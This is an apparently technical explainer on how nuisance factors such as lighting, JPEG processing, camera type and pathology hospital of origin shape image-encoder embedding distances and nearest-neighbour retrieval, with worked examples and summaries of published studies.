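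### Regressing distances on class and lighting

Representational similarity analysis starts from a table with a row and a column for every image, where each entry is the similarity or distance between two images' embeddings. It usually compares two such tables by correlating their corresponding entries. One table might come from an encoder and the other from a hypothesis, such as "images under the same light are similar".

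A regression can test several hypotheses at once. For images i and j, the equation is

d²ᵢⱼ = β₀ + β_class × Cᵢⱼ + β_light × Lᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The left-hand side is the squared distance between the two embeddings. C is 1 if the images belong to different classes and 0 if they belong to the same class, and L is defined the same way for lighting. Each coefficient is the average amount that a difference in its factor adds to the squared distance. The constant β₀ covers other differences, such as viewpoint, and e is the error for each pair.

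Take a dark and a bright photograph of a cup, and a dark and a bright photograph of a shoe. The six pairs might have these squared distances:

| Pair | Different class? | Different lighting? | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark cup, bright cup | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Dark shoe, bright shoe | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Dark cup, dark shoe | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bright cup, bright shoe | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Dark cup, bright shoe | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
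| Bright cup, dark shoe | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The average squared distance is 1.0 for pairs that differ only in lighting, 0.6 for pairs that differ only in class and 1.4 for pairs that differ in both. Fitting these averages gives β₀ = 0.2, β_class = 0.4 and β_light = 0.8, so a difference in lighting adds twice as much to the squared distance as a difference in class.

Each factor's contribution to the average squared distance is its coefficient multiplied by the fraction of pairs that differ in that factor. In a large, balanced collection with the same coefficients, half of random pairs would differ in class and half in lighting, so the average squared distance would be 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. Lighting would account for 50% of it, class for 25% and everything else for 25%.

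A hundred images give 4,950 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each image appears in 99 of them. Ordinary significance tests would therefore give p-values that are too small. A safer test is to repeatedly shuffle the lighting labels among images of the same class, recalculate the table of lighting differences and rerun the regression. The original coefficient is convincing if it is larger than nearly all the coefficients from the shuffled labels.

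The usual correlation between similarity matrices can miss weak factors, because it compares each factor with a matrix that also contains the effects of all the others. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which this correlation often failed to detect a real factor that contributed little variance. This is a drawback when testing whether lighting is encoded, and a probe is more sensitive for that purpose. It matters less when testing whether lighting is dominant, because a factor that contributes little to the matrix can't be dominant.

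### Confounded image sets

Correlating an encoder's table of distances with a table of lighting differences can be misleading when lighting is linked to content. Suppose an encoder ignores lighting and gives every stadium one embedding and every town hall another. In the collection with mostly dark stadiums and mostly bright town halls, two photographs differ in lighting 82% of the time if they show different kinds of building and 18% of the time if they show the same kind. The encoder's distances therefore correlate at 0.64 with the differences in lighting, although lighting has no effect on them.

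Including both factors in the regression solves this problem, because building type explains all the distances and the coefficient for lighting is zero. But if every stadium were dark and every town hall bright, the columns for building type and lighting would be identical, and no regression could separate their effects. The regression also can't correct for factors it leaves out. For example, if photographers used phones by day and larger cameras at night, part of the camera's effect would appear in the coefficient for lighting.

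*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) addresses a related problem in comparing networks. Two networks' similarity tables may resemble each other only because both networks preserve similarities already present in the input images, especially in their early layers. The proposed correction computes a similarity table for the inputs, uses regression to remove the part of each network's table that the input table can predict, and compares what remains. The corrected comparison could distinguish networks with similar learned features from random networks in cases where earlier measures failed.

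The correction would be risky in a study of lighting. Lighting changes strongly affect raw pixel distances, so removing everything those distances predict could remove much of the effect under study. The correction is suited to testing whether two encoders learned similar features. To measure how strongly lighting affects one encoder's distances, researchers should keep lighting in the table and include it as a factor in the regression.

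### Equal information with different similarities

Two encoders can contain the same information about lighting and still give different similarity tables. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows this with a model of four artificial neurons that respond to a direction on a circle, which could be the direction of a lamp around an object. The neurons' preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the lamp's direction and the neuron's preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

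Suppose a lamp shines on an object from the front, left, back and right in turn. If the neurons' preferred directions match these four positions, each position activates one neuron, and the embeddings for neighbouring positions have a similarity of 0. If the preferred directions all rotate by 45 degrees, each position activates two neurons at about 0.71. Neighbouring positions then share one active neuron, so their similarity is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. A linear readout can recover the lamp's direction perfectly in both cases, although the similarities differ. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in networks trained to encode images.

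A difference between two similarity tables therefore doesn't show that one encoder contains more information about lighting. It would still matter for a nearest-neighbour search of photographs with those four lamp positions, which uses the similarities themselves. But the difference depends on the positions tested. Averaged over all lamp directions, the similarity between embeddings for lamps 90 degrees apart is about 0.32 in both versions, because turning the preferences only changes which directions give high or low values. Researchers who test many evenly spaced lamp positions are therefore less likely to mistake this effect for a general difference in sensitivity to light.

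## Testing whether nuisance variables change the nearest neighbours

A regression on distances describes the average over all pairs of images, not the few closest images that a search returns. Changing the lighting of the candidates and searching again directly tests whether lighting affects those few.

### The crossed test

A crossed test runs the same query twice. In the first search, only the correct matches share the query's lighting, and in the second, only the wrong matches do. The candidates show the same objects both times, so if the top neighbour changes from one object to another, the lighting caused the change.

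In the earlier two-number embedding, classes A and B differ by 0.6, and dark and bright images differ by 0.9. Suppose the query is a dark A. The correct match shows A from a slightly different viewpoint, which adds 0.09 to its squared distance, and the wrong match shows B. The squared distances are:

| Search | Correct match (A) | Wrong match (B) | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct match dark, wrong match bright | 0.09 | 0.36 + 0.81 = 1.17 | A |
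| Correct match bright, wrong match dark | 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90 | 0.36 | B |

If both matches had the query's lighting, the correct one would be closer by 0.27. A difference in brightness adds 0.81, which is more than enough to make the wrong match closer. An effect of 0.30 would also be enough, though it is smaller than the 0.36 that separates the classes. A nuisance variable can therefore change the nearest neighbour without being dominant if some wrong match is similar enough to the query. If the wrong matches were much less similar, the same lighting effect might leave the nearest neighbour unchanged.

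### A protocol for lighting

A crossed test for the direction of light could work as follows:

1. Choose 300 objects, with several of each kind, such as ten mugs and ten staplers.
2. Photograph each object from two slightly different angles, first with a lamp on the left and then with it on the right. Keep the camera's exposure and white balance fixed.
3. Use one photograph as the query. The candidates are a photograph of the same object from the other angle and one photograph of each of the other 299 objects.
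4. Search four times: with all candidates in the query's lighting, with all candidates in the other lighting, with only the correct match in the query's lighting, and with only the wrong matches in the query's lighting.
5. Repeat this for every object, and calculate recall at 1 for each arrangement. This is the fraction of queries whose nearest neighbour shows the right object.

The difference in recall between the last two arrangements measures how much lighting affects the search. The first arrangement is the baseline, because some mugs may be hard to tell apart in any light. The second checks whether the change of light hides the details that identify an object. If recall stays high in the second arrangement but falls in the third, where only the wrong matches share the query's lighting, the embeddings still identify the object, but matching light affects the ranking more than the object's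 identity does.

Three hundred objects are enough to detect a large effect. Suppose 33 queries find the right object only when it shares their lighting, and 3 find it only when it doesn't. Recall then differs by 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 14 points. If the counts are 8 and 2, the difference is 2 points, with an interval of about 0 to 4. Narrowing that interval to between 1 and 3 points would take about 1,200 objects.

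Taking more photographs of the same objects helps less, because those photographs aren't independent. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (Kargın, 2026) studies image search for 306 bronze dwarf statues in Wrocław. To account for this dependence, it calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole statues, each with all its photographs.

Many existing collections don't show the same objects under different lights. Researchers can still count how many of a query's neighbours share its lighting, but they need to compare the result with the base rate. If a fraction p of the photographs are dark and the rest are bright, two random photographs share their lighting with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 50% for an even mix, 58% if 70% are dark and 82% if 90% are dark. In the last case, an 82% share of neighbours with the query's lighting would be no evidence of an effect. Even a share well above the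 base rate could arise because the content of the photographs is correlated with their lighting.

The way researchers take the photographs can also mislead them. Automatic exposure brightens a dim scene, so it can hide the effect of a weaker lamp. A lamp also lights the table behind a mug, so the neighbours may change because of the background. Brightening the photographs with software avoids both problems but doesn't move the shadows, so it tests a different nuisance variable.

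### Probing 47 encoders for processing and camera settings

Ramos and colleagues ran crossed tests for file processing and a partial version for camera type. They first used linear probes to find what information the embeddings contained. Of their 47 encoders, 24 were image-text, 11 supervised and 12 self-supervised.

To test whether encoders retain information about image processing, the researchers altered photographs from ImageNet and iNaturalist in randomly chosen ways, so a photograph's content gave no clue to how it had been processed. They used six kinds of JPEG compression, three strengths of sharpening, three image sizes and four methods of interpolation, which calculates the new pixels when an image is resized. On ImageNet, the probes exceeded 80% accuracy for compression, sharpening and resizing with some image-text encoders, compared with 17%, 33% and 33% for guessing. Interpolation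 was the hardest to identify, but accuracy with the best encoders was still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Supervised ConvNeXts, a newer kind of convolutional network, also retained much of this information, while self-supervised encoders generally retained the least.

Researchers can't randomly assign camera settings to photographs that already exist. For *FlickrExif*, Ramos, Stojnic and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with recorded settings, taking at most ten from each photographer in any month. They warn that night photographs may have higher values of ISO, the setting for the sensor's sensitivity to light.

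To stop the probes from relying on such links, the researchers masked the central 95% of every image, which left too little for the encoders to recognise the content. They also made sure that no photographer appeared in both the training and test sets. The probe still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time with every image-text encoder, and more than 30% of the time with some of them. Guessing would be right 11% of the time. With self-supervised encoders, the probe's accuracy never exceeded 30%. Accuracy was higher without the mask, which suggests that content and camera settings were related in this collection.

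### Five arrangements of the same photographs

The crossed test for processing used a nearest-neighbour classifier. On ImageNet it took a vote among the ten nearest training images, and on iNaturalist it used only the nearest one. For each test image, Ramos and colleagues processed the training images in five different arrangements:

| Set-up | Training images of the correct class | Training images of other classes |
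|---|---|---|
| All-same (baseline) | Same processing as the test image | Same processing as the test image |
| All-diff | Different processing | Different processing |
| Pos-same | Same processing as the test image | Different processing |
| Neg-same | Different processing | Same processing as the test image |
| Uniform | Random processing | Random processing |

For some encoders, accuracy differed greatly between pos-same and neg-same, the two halves of the crossed test. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly had no significant effect. Image-text encoders were the most sensitive, followed by some supervised encoders, mainly ConvNeXts. Self-supervised encoders were the least sensitive.

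In the conference version of the study, Ramos and colleagues show one query's ten nearest neighbours from an image-text ConvNeXt, one of the encoders most affected by compression. Four of the ten belonged to the correct class when all the images had the same compression, eight when only the correct class shared the query's compression, and two when only the other classes did. Since such differences in compression are often invisible, someone looking at the two correct and eight wrong neighbours would probably not guess the cause.

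In the all-diff and uniform set-ups, accuracy was typically only slightly below the baseline. In the all-diff set-up, every training image differed from the test image in the same way, so none had an advantage. The small loss there suggests that the processing left most of the information about content intact. The large loss in the neg-same set-up must then come mainly from the advantage it gives to the wrong classes.

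The loss in the uniform set-up is probably small for a different reason. Each image gets one of six kinds of compression at random, so about one in six training images has the same kind as the test image. An ImageNet class has around 1,280 training images, so more than 200 images of the correct class also share the test image's compression. The classifier can find its ten neighbours among these. In the earlier example, adding another dark image of class A corrected the search in the same way.

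Large effects therefore occur only with an unfavourable collection. No fixed collection could be unfavourable in this way for every query, because which classes are wrong depends on the query, so the researchers had to build a separate training set for each test image. But a fixed collection can be unfavourable for particular queries. For example, if the collection shows the stadium only at evening matches, a morning photograph of it may share its lighting only with photographs of other buildings. Average accuracy could be good despite many failures on such queries.

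### Neighbours from the same kind of camera

Ramos and colleagues also measured how often a Flickr photograph's neighbours came from the same type of camera, a smartphone or another digital camera:

| Encoder | Training | Of the 10 nearest | Of the 50 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Image-text | 70.0% | 67.6% |
| SigLIP | Image-text | 59.0% | 56.4% |
| MoCo v3 | Self-supervised | 58.3% | 54.8% |
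| ConvNeXt | Supervised | 57.1% | 55.2% |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 54.1% | 53.0% |
| Vision transformer | Supervised | 53.1% | 52.4% |

The study doesn't give a base rate for these figures, but the baseline for the related probe in the conference version is 50%, which suggests an even mix of the two camera types. In the table, 52.4% of the supervised vision transformer's 50 nearest neighbours share the query's camera type. Unless this encoder tends to match photographs from opposite camera types, the base rate can't be higher than that, so neither type can account for more than about 61% of the photographs. CLIP's 70.0% is therefore at least 17 points above the base rate, while DINOv2's figure is only about 2 to 4 points above it.

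Some of CLIP's result may come from the content of the photographs rather than from traces left by the camera, because the researchers didn't mask these images. People may photograph different things with phones than with larger cameras, and some neighbours may be pictures that the same person took on the same day. The effect was much smaller for DINOv2 on the same kind of photographs. Content could therefore explain the whole gap only if it influenced the two encoders very differently, which is possible because they learned from different tasks.

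A second collection, PairCams, largely removes this difficulty. It contains 730 pairs of photographs, and each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle under nearly identical conditions. One photograph comes from a digital camera released in 2014 or earlier, and the other from a smartphone, nearly always one released in 2018 or later. The researchers used one photograph as the query and ran two searches for its partner. The wrong candidates came from the query's type of camera in one search and from the partner's type in the other.

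All the encoders did better when the wrong candidates came from the partner's type of camera. Image-text encoders showed the largest differences, and self-supervised ones were among the smallest. One encoder's recall at 1 was nearly perfect in this easier search but fell below 0.85 in the harder one. It still ranked the right photograph first for roughly five queries in six, so Ramos and colleagues overstate the result when they write that encoders "consistently fail" in the harder search. A loss of about 15 points is still serious when the right answer is an almost identical picture.

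This is only part of a crossed test, because the correct match always comes from the other type of camera. The test also can't show which difference between the cameras matters. All the cameras used automatic exposure and white balance, so the photographs in a pair may differ in brightness and colour as well as in sharpness, noise and compression. Some of the effect could come from brightness and colour differences like those caused by lighting.

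### Retraining with random colour changes

Self-supervised training usually includes strong random changes to each image, while standard image-text training doesn't. Ramos and colleagues tested whether this explains the difference between the two families. They trained CLIP-style encoders on about 15 million images paired with text, with and without random colour changes, greyscale and blur similar to those used for DINOv2. Some encoders started from random weights and others from a model already trained on a much larger collection.

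The added changes made the probes for processing much less accurate and greatly reduced the effect of processing on the nearest-neighbour classifier. Probes for camera settings also became less accurate, but the drop was smaller and less consistent. These results are stronger evidence than a comparison of published encoders, which also differ in their data and size. However, the results don't separate the effect of colour changes from that of blur, which may directly teach an encoder to ignore the fine detail that compression and sharpening alter.

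Random changes to training images also can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP was trained without heavy changes yet retained less information about some properties, such as JPEG compression, than other image-text encoders. Ramos and colleagues say they can't definitively identify the cause, partly because the training data and methods are often private.

### Exposure and sensor settings

Ramos and colleagues tested effects on nearest neighbours only for processing and camera type. For exposure, aperture (the size of the lens opening) and ISO, they tested only whether a probe could predict the setting from the embedding, which is weak evidence of an effect on distance.

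"Exposure" in these probes means how long the camera let in light, from 1/1,000 to 1/30 of a second. A camera on automatic settings uses shorter times in brighter light, so two photographs with very different exposure times can look equally bright. Predicting exposure time is therefore different from predicting brightness, and is even weaker evidence about whether brightness affects the neighbours.

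### Photographers in an ordinary collection

Kargın's test on photographs of statues is closer to ordinary use, because nobody arranged the photographs to favour wrong matches. The collection has 1,691 Wikimedia Commons photographs by 122 people. Pictures by one photographer often share a camera and an editing style, and sometimes come from a single visit, so they are likely to share lighting as well. Kargın measured how much search accuracy depended on having other pictures by the query's photographer in the collection.

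For each query, the study removed all other photographs by the same person and checked whether the nearest remaining photograph showed the right statue. With DINOv2, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 81.8%. Most of this loss was simply due to having fewer photographs. When Kargın instead removed the same number of photographs at random, while keeping the same number of the correct statue, accuracy was 84.5%. The remaining loss can be attributed to the photographer:

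| Encoder | Loss due to the photographer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 13.2 points | 10.5 to 16.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 6.2 points | 3.9 to 8.7 |
| DINOv2 | 2.6 points | 1.0 to 4.3 |
| DINOv3 | 1.7 points | −0.3 to 3.7 |

Without the control, the effect of the photographer on DINOv2 would have appeared almost five times as large. The image-text encoders lost more than the self-supervised ones, as Ramos and colleagues also found. The result for CLIP also shows that conditions shared by a photographer's pictures can matter a good deal even in a collection that nobody designed to be difficult.

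The photographer also determines the viewpoint, background and camera, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lighting. Kargın's comparison of phones with other cameras is closer to a test of one factor, but it includes only 51 phone photographs. When used as queries, these scored 15.6 points lower than the other cameras' photographs with CLIP and about 5 points lower with DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. The study gives no uncertainty intervals for these differences, and the phone photographs may show different statues from the others.

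### Testing lighting directly

Few published tests seem to vary only the lighting and then check the nearest neighbours. One is in *Are These the Same Apple?* (2023), where Kotar, Tian and colleagues studied whether image similarity follows an object's identity. They built CUTE, a collection of 18,000 photographs of 180 objects in 50 categories. They photographed each object on a turntable from 24 angles under four lighting conditions. Three conditions used a single panel of lights on the left, on the right or behind the object, and the fourth had all three panels off.

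The main comparisons used two similar objects from each category, such as two apples. For the lighting test, each group contained eight photographs, showing both apples from a similar angle under all four lights. With one photograph as the query, three of the seven candidates showed the same apple under other lights, and four showed the other apple. The only candidate that shared the query's lighting showed the wrong apple, which makes this the unfavourable half of a crossed test. A random choice would be right three times in seven, or 43% of the time.

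Two other tests help to interpret the result. In one, the lighting stayed fixed and the candidates showed both objects from different angles. In the other, the candidates were all 199 other photographs of the two objects, including four of each in everyday settings. The nearest neighbour showed the right object in the following percentages of searches:

| Encoder | Lighting varies | Lighting varies, background removed | Angle varies, lighting fixed | All photographs |
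|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38.8% | 75.0% | 98.2% | 94.9% |
| DINO | 37.0% | 63.0% | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| DINOv2 | 82.3% | 85.5% | 97.2% | 95.7% |

With CLIP and DINO, the search did slightly worse than random choice when the lighting varied. When the lighting was fixed, it almost always found the right object, even though the object had turned by about 15 degrees between neighbouring photographs. These two encoders could therefore distinguish the objects, but a change of light often outweighed the difference between two similar ones. With DINOv2, the search usually found the right object despite the change in lighting, but still failed for about one query in six.

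In this test, the self-supervised encoders don't follow the pattern seen for compression and camera type. DINO's training includes strong random colour changes, yet it did no better than CLIP, perhaps because those changes don't teach an encoder to ignore the direction of the light. DINOv2 was trained on far more images and with an additional task. Either could explain its better result, and the test can't separate the two.

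Removing the background nearly doubled CLIP's score and raised DINO's considerably. The lights fell on the surface around the apple as well as on the apple, and the background contained no information about which apple it was. Much of the lighting effect for these encoders therefore probably came from the background. Kotar and colleagues' own method did best in the lighting test, finding the right object 89.0% of the time. It averages DINOv2's vectors for only the patches that show the object.

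When the search could use all the photographs, every encoder was right more than 93% of the time, because most queries had candidates showing the same object in the same light from a slightly different angle. This agrees with Ramos and colleagues' results in their uniform set-up. Lighting caused many errors only when the collection had no image that matched the query in both object and lighting.

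The CUTE lighting test had no swapped version in which only the right object shared the query's light. It had thousands of queries but only 50 pairs of objects, so the percentages are less certain than they would be if every query used a different pair. Even so, the difference between DINOv2 and the other two encoders is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The objects in each pair were also very similar, and a search would probably make far fewer errors if it only had to distinguish objects as different as apples and hammers.

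Kotar and colleagues also tested the photographs from everyday settings, where the candidates included a different object photographed in the same location as the query. The search found the right object for 3.8% of queries with DINO, 13.3% with CLIP and 47.3% with DINOv2. In these groups the background and camera changed along with the lighting, so the contribution of each is unknown.

Some newer studies examine lighting without testing nearest neighbours. *PI-Light* (2026), which studies software for relighting photographs, compared DINOv2 features for images of one scene. Two pairs with different lighting had cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97, whereas a pair with the same lighting had a similarity of 0.90 when one image was visibly degraded. This agrees with DINOv2's good result on CUTE, but the example has only four images, and degrading an image isn't the same as replacing the object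 in it. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) trains encoders to represent lighting explicitly and evaluates them on image classification and object detection.

### Photographs with controlled lighting

Larger collections with controlled lighting exist, but researchers have mainly used them for other purposes. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, which contains 202,000 photographs of 2,000 ImageNet pictures. They showed each picture on a screen in a dark room and photographed it with the ceiling lamps on and off, using many combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. They tested how robust classifiers were to these changes and whether existing methods could detect unusual images. Some settings made a picture so dark or bright that its essential features disappeared.

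Ramos and colleagues trained probes on part of ImageNet-ES and could predict the aperture, ISO and shutter speed well above chance with encoders from all three families. Each picture appears under every combination of manual settings, so its content gives little help in predicting them. However, the settings cover a wide range, with ISO from 200 to 12,800, so many of the differences are easy to see. They didn't probe for whether the lamps were on, or test whether the settings change the nearest neighbours.

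A screen produces its own light, so switching on a ceiling lamp affects it differently from an ordinary object. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a later collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse, which avoids this by using objects that don't emit light. The paper reports 192,000 photographs with a broader range of lighting. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the objects are printed pictures, and there are six lighting conditions. A print is flat, so moving a lamp can't change the shading on a pictured nose or the shadow behind a pictured cup.

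Researchers could run a crossed test on ImageNet-ES without taking new photographs. Its test set has five different pictures in each of 200 categories, all photographed under the same settings. The query would be one picture photographed with the lamps off. The correct matches would be the other four pictures in its category, and the wrong matches would be the 995 pictures in the other categories. One search would use the lamps-off versions of the correct matches and the lamps-on versions of the wrong ones, and a second search would reverse this. All the photographs should use the same ISO, shutter speed and aperture, so that only the lamps differ. A test of light direction would still need solid objects or realistic renderings of them. Rendered collections such as *PUG* (2023), which offers photorealistic images with controllable content, could make it practical to test thousands of objects.

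## Stain colour and hospital of origin in pathology images

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue, often as digital images. These images carry traces of the hospital that prepared them. The hospital is a nuisance variable for most diagnostic questions, because a different stain or scanner wouldn't change the patient's disease. Several research groups have measured how strongly the hospital of origin affects which images are nearest neighbours.

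### How tissue slides get their colours

A laboratory preserves the tissue, usually in formalin, and sets it in wax. A technician then cuts slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and mounts them on glass. The slices are almost transparent, so the laboratory adds two dyes. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most other structures pink. Pathologists call the combination H&E. A scanner photographs the slide at high magnification, and software cuts the huge image into small tiles for the encoder.

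Laboratories use different dye recipes and staining times, and their scanners reproduce colours differently. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) shows tiles from Camelyon, a Dutch collection of lymph node slides. The tiles from the hospital in Utrecht are markedly more purple than those from the one in Nijmegen.

A pathologist who is unsure about an unusual tumour can search an archive for similar cases. The system shows the new image's nearest neighbours with their recorded diagnoses. The pathologist can compare the cells and may take agreement among the neighbours as support for a diagnosis. The embeddings used to find these neighbours can come from pathology foundation models, which are encoders trained on large numbers of tissue images.

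### Identifying the hospital from the embedding

*Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) tested how well nine pathology encoders preserve information about the hospital of origin. The study used Camelyon lymph node slides from Utrecht and Nijmegen, and lung cancer slides from five hospitals and tissue banks. No patient appeared in both the training and test sets. With most encoders, linear probes identified the source of over 90% of the lung tiles, and they were almost perfect on the lymph node tiles.

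With most encoders, a vote among the five nearest tiles also identified the source hospital for more than 75% of lung tiles and 90% of lymph node tiles. Neighbours therefore tend to come from the same hospital. They may also show the same kind of tissue, so this result doesn't establish whether hospital or tissue type matters more.

### The robustness index

To compare the two influences, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the robustness index. It takes the k nearest neighbours of every image, by cosine similarity, and divides one count by another:

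index = (neighbours of the same biological class) / (neighbours from the same hospital)

Both counts are totals over all images. Here is an invented example with two tumour images and ten neighbours for each:

| Neighbours | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, same hospital | 4 | 6 |
| Same class, other hospital | 1 | 3 |
| Other class, same hospital | 3 | 1 |
| Other class, other hospital | 2 | 0 |

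Image 1 has five neighbours of its own class and seven from its own hospital, so its index is 5/7 ≈ 0.71. Image 2 has nine of its own class and seven from its own hospital, so its index is 9/7 ≈ 1.29. The index for both images together is 14/14 = 1, although the hospital has more influence on the first image's neighbours and the class has more influence on the second's.

De Jong and colleagues used 2,000 tiles from a public cancer archive, covering five cancer types, each from a different organ, and five hospitals or tissue banks. They set k to 50. Of ten foundation models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74.

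Two random tiles from this collection share a cancer type 21% of the time and a hospital 21% of the time, so an embedding with no information about either would also score about 1. Scores below 1 therefore mean that the hospital influenced the neighbours more than the organ did. However, some tiles may not show enough tissue structure to identify the organ, which would lower the index for any encoder.

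The errors also seem to be linked to the hospital. De Jong and colleagues took breast and colon tiles that a nearest-neighbour vote had misclassified and examined the neighbours that voted for the wrong class. If the hospital had no effect, about one in five of these neighbours would come from the same hospital as the misclassified tile. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

### PathoROB and a margin for every tile

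A larger team, including Kömen and de Jong, later revised the index for a public benchmark called PathoROB. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, the benchmark contains around 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centres. The revised index leaves out neighbours that share both class and hospital, or neither:

index = (same class, other hospital) / (same class, other hospital + other class, same hospital)

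In the invented example, image 1 now scores 1/4 = 0.25, image 2 scores 3/4 = 0.75, and the two together score 4/8 = 0.5. For the same set of neighbours, a score of 0.5 always corresponds to 1 on the old scale, because neighbours that share both properties add equally to both old counts. The new version also excludes neighbours from the query's own slide.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which introduces a prostate cancer benchmark, reports that 20 encoders scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on PathoROB. According to BIFOLD, image-text models and larger models trained on more varied data were among the best. In ordinary photographs, by contrast, Ramos and colleagues found that image-text encoders were the most sensitive to camera traces.

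Grisi and colleagues object that the revised index ignores many tiles. On the lymph node images it used only 11 neighbours per tile, and for 54% to 90% of tiles, depending on the encoder, none of these neighbours was informative. Most shared both the tile's tissue type and its hospital. The researchers therefore proposed a margin that gives every tile a score:

margin = (d_wrong − d_right) / (d_wrong + d_right)

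Here d_right is the average distance to the five nearest tiles of the same tissue type from another hospital, and d_wrong is the average distance to the five nearest tiles of a different type from the same hospital. This resembles the unfavourable half of a crossed neighbour test. A negative margin means that the wrong tissue from the same hospital is closer. On the Camelyon tiles, which show either tumour or normal tissue, selected encoders had these results:

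| Encoder | Revised index | Tissue type identified | Hospital identified | Tiles with a zero or negative margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.806 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| Virchow | 0.751 | 98.0% | 94.4% | 22.1% |
| UNI2-h | 0.515 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 37.0% |
| UNI | 0.108 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 93.2% |

The two identification rates come from a vote among each tile's 11 nearest neighbours. The vote identified tissue type well even with Phikon-v2, because the collection has 5,100 tiles for each combination of tissue and hospital, so most tiles had neighbours that matched them in both. The margins indicate what would happen without those neighbours.

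Training on tissue images doesn't necessarily reduce the hospital's influence. A DINOv2 encoder trained on ordinary photographs had an index of 0.561, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology encoders in the study by Grisi and colleagues, although it was the least accurate at identifying tissue type.

The index depends on the image collection, as does the extent to which nuisance variables dominate similarity. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* that UNI2-h scored 0.54 on the lymph node tiles but 0.92 on a set of oesophagus tiles.

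### Training data in which hospital predicts diagnosis

Hospitals often contribute different mixes of cases to a collection. If one sends mostly tumours and another mostly healthy tissue, a classifier can use the hospital to predict the diagnosis. Kömen and colleagues created this problem deliberately by varying the proportion of tumours from each of the two Dutch hospitals. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish tumour from normal tissue, using 30,000 lymph node tiles.

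In the most extreme training set, every tumour tile came from Nijmegen and every normal tile from Utrecht. The test tiles had the opposite arrangement. Accuracy fell from over 90% with balanced training data to below the 50% expected from guessing, because the classifiers had learned to associate Nijmegen with cancer.

That set is unusually hard, but accuracy already fell substantially when tumours made up 83% of the training tiles from Nijmegen and 17% of those from Utrecht. Newer encoders, such as UNI and Virchow, performed somewhat better with partly unbalanced data than older ones, although they encoded the hospital more strongly.

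Grisi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 20 encoders and found that those with higher median margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93 on three collections when the test tiles came from hospitals in the training set, and between 0.64 and 0.85 when they came from new hospitals. Measurements of neighbours can therefore help predict how a classifier on the same embeddings will fail.

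### Stain normalisation and batch correction

Stain normalisation changes an image's colours before the encoder processes it. The Reinhard method adjusts the average and spread of each colour channel to match a reference. The Macenko method estimates the colours of the two dyes in an image and replaces them with reference colours.

Kömen and colleagues tested both. For most encoders, linear probes could still identify the source hospital of over 80% of the lung tiles and over 97% of the lymph node tiles after normalisation. Normalisation affected distance-based classifiers more, which suggests that it removed some of the most prominent differences between hospitals but left subtler ones. It may therefore help a search for similar cases more than the probe results suggest. It also improved tumour classification when the training data were unbalanced, but accuracy in the most extreme case stayed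 below 50%.

Batch correction changes the embeddings instead of the images. The simplest form subtracts each hospital's average embedding, so that all hospitals share the same average. ComBat, a method from genetics, also adjusts the spread of each embedding dimension. Filiot and colleagues found some support for this approach in one encoder, where changing the scanner appeared to shift all the tiles from a slide in nearly the same direction.

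The difficulty is that hospitals also differ in their patients. Suppose one number in an embedding is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, whatever the hospital. Tumours make up 80% of hospital A's tiles and 20% of hospital B's. Subtracting the hospital averages gives these values:

- Tumour from A: 1 − 0.8 = 0.2
- Normal tissue from A: 0 − 0.8 = −0.8
- Tumour from B: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- Normal tissue from B: 0 − 0.2 = −0.2

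A tumour from hospital A is now 0.4 away from normal tissue from hospital B but 0.6 away from a tumour from B. There was no hospital effect to remove, and the correction created an error. ComBat can account for known diagnoses when it estimates the adjustment, but a new case has no diagnosis yet.

BIFOLD reports that corrections applied after training substantially reduced the risk of errors caused by the hospital of origin on PathoROB, but didn't eliminate it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* likewise reports that performance still dropped across medical centres even when researchers combined stain normalisation with batch correction.

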